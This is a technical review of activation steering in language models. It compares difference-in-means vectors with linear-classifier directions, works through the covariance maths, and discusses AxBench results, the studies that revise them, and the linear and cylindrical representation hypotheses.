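Steering toward Arabic mostly failed, even though the classifiers were accurate. Huang and Wang concluded that steering can switch between abilities a model already has but can't create new ones, since Llama 3 also struggled when they asked it directly for Arabic. This can't fully explain the failure, because a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for Arabic wrote an Arabic recipe on request but still produced nonsense when steered toward Arabic.

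Two other results puzzled the researchers. They trained several vectors for French, some from questions written in French and others from English questions that asked for a French answer. The vectors had similar effects on the output but pointed in rather different directions. They also plotted the two sets of activations along their main principal components. In later layers the sets overlapped, yet the classifiers still separated them with 99% accuracy on test examples.

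### Four directions from the same examples

The mathematics of the recipes explains how the plots and the classifiers could disagree. Suppose that activations with and without the concept follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The log of the ratio between the two probability densities at an activation e is

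log [p₁(e) / p₀(e)] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹e + constant

The terms that are quadratic in e cancel because both distributions have the same Σ. The best boundary is therefore flat, and its normal is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the numbers all vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated. Multiplying the difference in means by Σ⁻¹ then changes only its length, so the classifier's normal has the same direction.

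Now take activations of two numbers with a difference in means of (1, 0), unit variances and a correlation of 0.8. The inverse covariance matrix is proportional to

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 | 1 |

so w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference in means. Principal components lie on the other side. The accuracy figures assume equal numbers of examples with and without the concept and a threshold halfway between the means:

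| Recipe | Unit vector | Angle from difference in means | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |
| Linear classifier | (0.78, −0.62) | −39° | 80% |
| First principal component of differences, random pairs | (0.81, 0.59) | +36° | 62% |
| First principal component of all activations | (0.76, 0.65) | +41° | 61% |

Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first makes the concept easier to detect, even though the second number has the same average with and without the concept. The two numbers tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the subtraction removes much of this shared variation.

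Principal components instead capture the shared variation, because they are the directions in which the data varies most. This probably explains why Huang and Wang's plots overlapped. If the concept is most visible in directions where the activations vary little, a plot of the largest principal components won't show it, but a classifier can still find it.

Pairing helps only when the pairs are well matched. If both examples in a pair share a topic and style, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the unrelated variation, and the first principal component approaches the difference in means. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, tests the paired and unpaired versions separately.

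The angle between the classifier's normal and the difference in means depends on how unevenly the activations vary. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that the two stay closely aligned if the covariance, after regularization, isn't too uneven. With κ as the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest, the cosine between them satisfies

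cos θ ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

In the example κ is 9, so the angle can't exceed 53 degrees. At κ = 100 it could reach 79 degrees.

Something similar can happen in real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes activations that overlap considerably along the difference-in-means direction, but a linear classifier separates them relatively well.

### Why a good separator can be a poor steering direction

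In the example, steering along the classifier's normal also changes a number unrelated to the concept. A push that raises the first number by 1 lowers the second by 0.8, so an activation that starts at (0, 0), the average without the concept, ends up at (1, −0.8). The examples rarely contain this combination because the two numbers usually rise together. If the second number affects formality, the reply will also become more or less formal. A push along the difference in means would take the activation to (1, 0), the average of the concept examples.

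The choice of direction can also reverse a TCAV result. Suppose the class score is 0.5a₁ + a₂. Its sensitivity to the difference in means is 0.5, so every input counts as positive and the TCAV score is 1. The class score's sensitivity to the classifier's vector is 0.5 × 0.78 − 0.62 = −0.23, so the TCAV score is 0.

*Navigating Neural Space* calls the classifier's vector a filter and recommends replacing it with a pattern. A filter shows how to combine the numbers in an activation to detect a concept, while a pattern shows how those numbers change when the concept is present. The pattern-based vector comes from predicting each number separately from the concept label y:

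v = Cov(e, y) / Var(y)

If y is 1 for the concept and 0 otherwise, and a share π of the examples contain the concept, then

Cov(e, y) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)
Var(y) = π(1 − π)

The pattern is therefore exactly μ₁ − μ₀, the difference in means. For yes-or-no labels, pattern-based vectors are the same as those from this existing method, with a new justification. The formula gives a new vector only when the labels are graded.

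The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues argued in 2014 that a classifier's weights shouldn't be read as a map of the signal, and they showed that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it into a pattern. In the example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which has the same direction as the difference in means.

*Navigating Neural Space* tested the two kinds of vector on images where a concept could be added or removed. The test images included photographs of skin lesions with added timestamps, brightened X-rays of hands, and computer-generated birds with altered body parts. The paper compared each vector with the resulting change in the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the actual change, while the classifiers' vectors separated the examples better.

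This test somewhat favors the difference in means, because the actual change is also a difference between images with and without the concept. It still shows that a classifier's vector can poorly describe how adding a concept changes the activations.

This doesn't prove that the difference in means steers better. If the rest of the network combines the numbers exactly as the classifier does, a push along the classifier's vector changes the output more than an equally long push in any other direction. Only experiments can show which vector steers better more often.

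Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between the two recipes:

v is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This direction is close to the classifier's normal when λ is very small and close to the difference in means when λ is very large. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives an angle of 22 degrees. The experiments measured truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. To make the comparison fair, the steering strength was adjusted so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

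For both concepts and in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detection direction was. But for sentiment, a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference in means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kinds of text were used for detection and steering, so it may not carry over to other uses.

### What AxBench found

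*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors with prompting and fine-tuning on detection and steering. The tests used 500 concepts, taken from published labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

In the detection task, each method had to recognize text containing a given concept. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method tried to bring the concept into the reply. A language model then rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

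score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing the concept into a reply that ignores the question. These are the averages over the four combinations of model and layer:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
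| Fine-tuning, LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component, paired | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component, unpaired | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept from text that expresses it.

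The linear probe and the difference in means were almost equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. This fits the idea that a good separator can steer badly. In the two-number example, though, the classifier was also better at detection. The probes may have lacked that advantage because they had far fewer training examples than there are numbers in an activation, so they couldn't reliably learn which numbers vary together.

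Even the difference in means scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. Prompting had an advantage because chat models are trained to follow instructions, which the steering task rewards. The task also mostly involves bringing a subject into a reply, which is very different from making a model safer. In the GCAV experiments, an instruction to avoid toxic text slightly raised Llama 2's toxicity score. AxBench doesn't test how well steering or prompting works against a user who is trying to defeat it.

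### Revisions since AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because many of the published feature labels were poor. They relabeled features in Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature.

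With the new labels, the features scored close to LoRA on AxBench but still below prompting. The new labels also raised the scores for prompting, probably because they were simpler than the original descriptions. On the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed.

This is good evidence that some autoencoder features steer well, but it isn't a direct rerun of AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that scored poorly on a separate measure of steering, then kept at most 50 feature-label pairs per website. In AxBench, a method had to handle whichever concept it was given. An autoencoder may have no good feature for the particular concept a developer needs to control.

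They also found replies that discussed the right concept but received a concept rating of 0, so the AxBench scores may be too low for some methods. They still don't recommend feature steering for products, describing it as "controlled damage" to the model.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) challenges AxBench's other main result, that prompting outperforms steering. It introduces a steering method that imitates the changes a prompt makes to the activations, and reports higher scores than prompting on two parts of AxBench, one for each size of Gemma 2. The scores rose because the replies expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the replies also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. In other tests, adding steering to a prompt improved instruction-following but made some models less coherent.

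Prompting is therefore no longer clearly ahead of every steering method on this benchmark. But the improvements came from choosing better features and from training a method to imitate prompts, so they don't strengthen the case for the ordinary probe vector.

### Whether a concept is a single direction

Most vectors scored low on AxBench, but ReFT-r1, which also steers along one direction per concept, scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. For many concepts, a better direction existed than the usual methods found. This is evidence against concluding from the low scores that concepts aren't single directions.

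The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions, and that moving an activation along a concept's direction changes that concept in the output. A stronger version adds that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions, under a suitable definition of angle, so steering one does not change the others.

The way language models choose tokens gives the hypothesis some support. The model scores each token w by the dot product of its final activation e with a vector g_w for that token. The log-odds of one token against another are then

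log [P(w) / P(u)] = e·(g_w − g_u)

Adding a fixed vector to e changes these log-odds by the same amount in every context. This is exact only for the final activation, because a vector added at an earlier layer passes through non-linear steps and its effect can depend on the prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues extend this idea to whole concepts. They treat a model as having a degree of belief that a concept applies, such as a particular personality. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, while steering changes how likely the model considered it beforehand. With N examples and a steering strength m, the account can be written as

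log-odds of the concept = b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting point and a, γ and α are fitted to the model's behavior. Because the terms add up, a push that does little by itself can have a large effect when combined with examples. Suppose b is −6, the examples add 4 and the push adds 3:

| | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2% | 5% |
| With examples | 12% | 73% |

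The same arithmetic might help explain why Li and colleagues found that steering only slightly changed answers to plain harmful requests but had much larger effects under attack.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personalities, including narcissism and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 examples of how such a person would answer yes-or-no questions, then answered a new one. "Yes" matched the personality on half the questions, so steering couldn't succeed by simply making "Yes" more likely. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

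The fit is impressive, but the held-out data came from other steering strengths for the same personalities, so it doesn't show that the formula would work for a new concept without refitting. The task also offers only two answers, so a single direction is more likely to be enough than it would be for an open-ended reply, which can go wrong in many ways.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the idea that concepts are directions but reject the claim that independent concepts can all be perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, and a model may represent more concepts than that. If it does, some directions must overlap, so steering one concept also changes others.

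The overlaps could still be tiny, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. A model could therefore represent a very large number of concepts with little interference between any two. Small overlaps can add up when many concepts are active, but the number of dimensions doesn't show how much these overlaps matter in practice.

Gao and colleagues argue that overlap makes the effect of a vector depend on the prompt. For each prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the line from the current activation to one that would produce a fluent reply expressing the concept. An ordinary steering vector, averaged over many examples, usually points partly away from this axis. The part perpendicular to the axis can promote or suppress the concept, depending on which other concepts it affects, so two vectors at the same angle to the axis can give different results.

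In tests with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B, shrinking the sideways part of a vector meant Gemma needed stronger steering before the concept appeared, but kept the replies coherent for longer. So the part of a steering vector that looks like error may contribute to its effect while making replies less fluent.

They also checked whether prompts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits their claim that you can't predict the outcome for a single prompt from its axis, but it would also fit noisy measurements or concepts that aren't linear.

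The evidence for the cylinder itself is weaker. To map it for a prompt, Gao and colleagues started with vectors of 20 different lengths along the expected axis, optimized each for 30 steps, and took the first principal component of the results as the axis. Because the vectors all started on one line, their first principal component would tend to lie along that line.

Other findings suggest that some concepts need more than one direction. Several directions can control refusal in the same model, and Huang and Wang's different French vectors had similar effects. Gao and colleagues also cite research that found circular representations. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction could represent a position on it. A vector can also represent more than its label. Nicolson and colleagues found that a vector trained on pictures with stripes on one side could represent their position as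 well as the stripes.

Vectors may also transfer between models better for detecting a concept than for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker learned a linear map between each pair of models from neutral text and used it to transfer vectors from one model to the other. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance detection performance of the target model's own probes. The difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria.

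The belief account and the cylindrical hypothesis differ most clearly on individual prompts. According to Bigelow and colleagues, steering changes a concept's log-odds by the same amount for every input, while Gao and colleagues hold that the effect depends on each prompt's mix of concepts. The average effect can be predictable under either account, so a good fit to averages doesn't show which is right. A better test would be to apply one vector at one strength to many prompts and measure the change in log-odds for each. If the changes differed by much more than measurement error, the belief account would have to include a separate steering term for each prompt.
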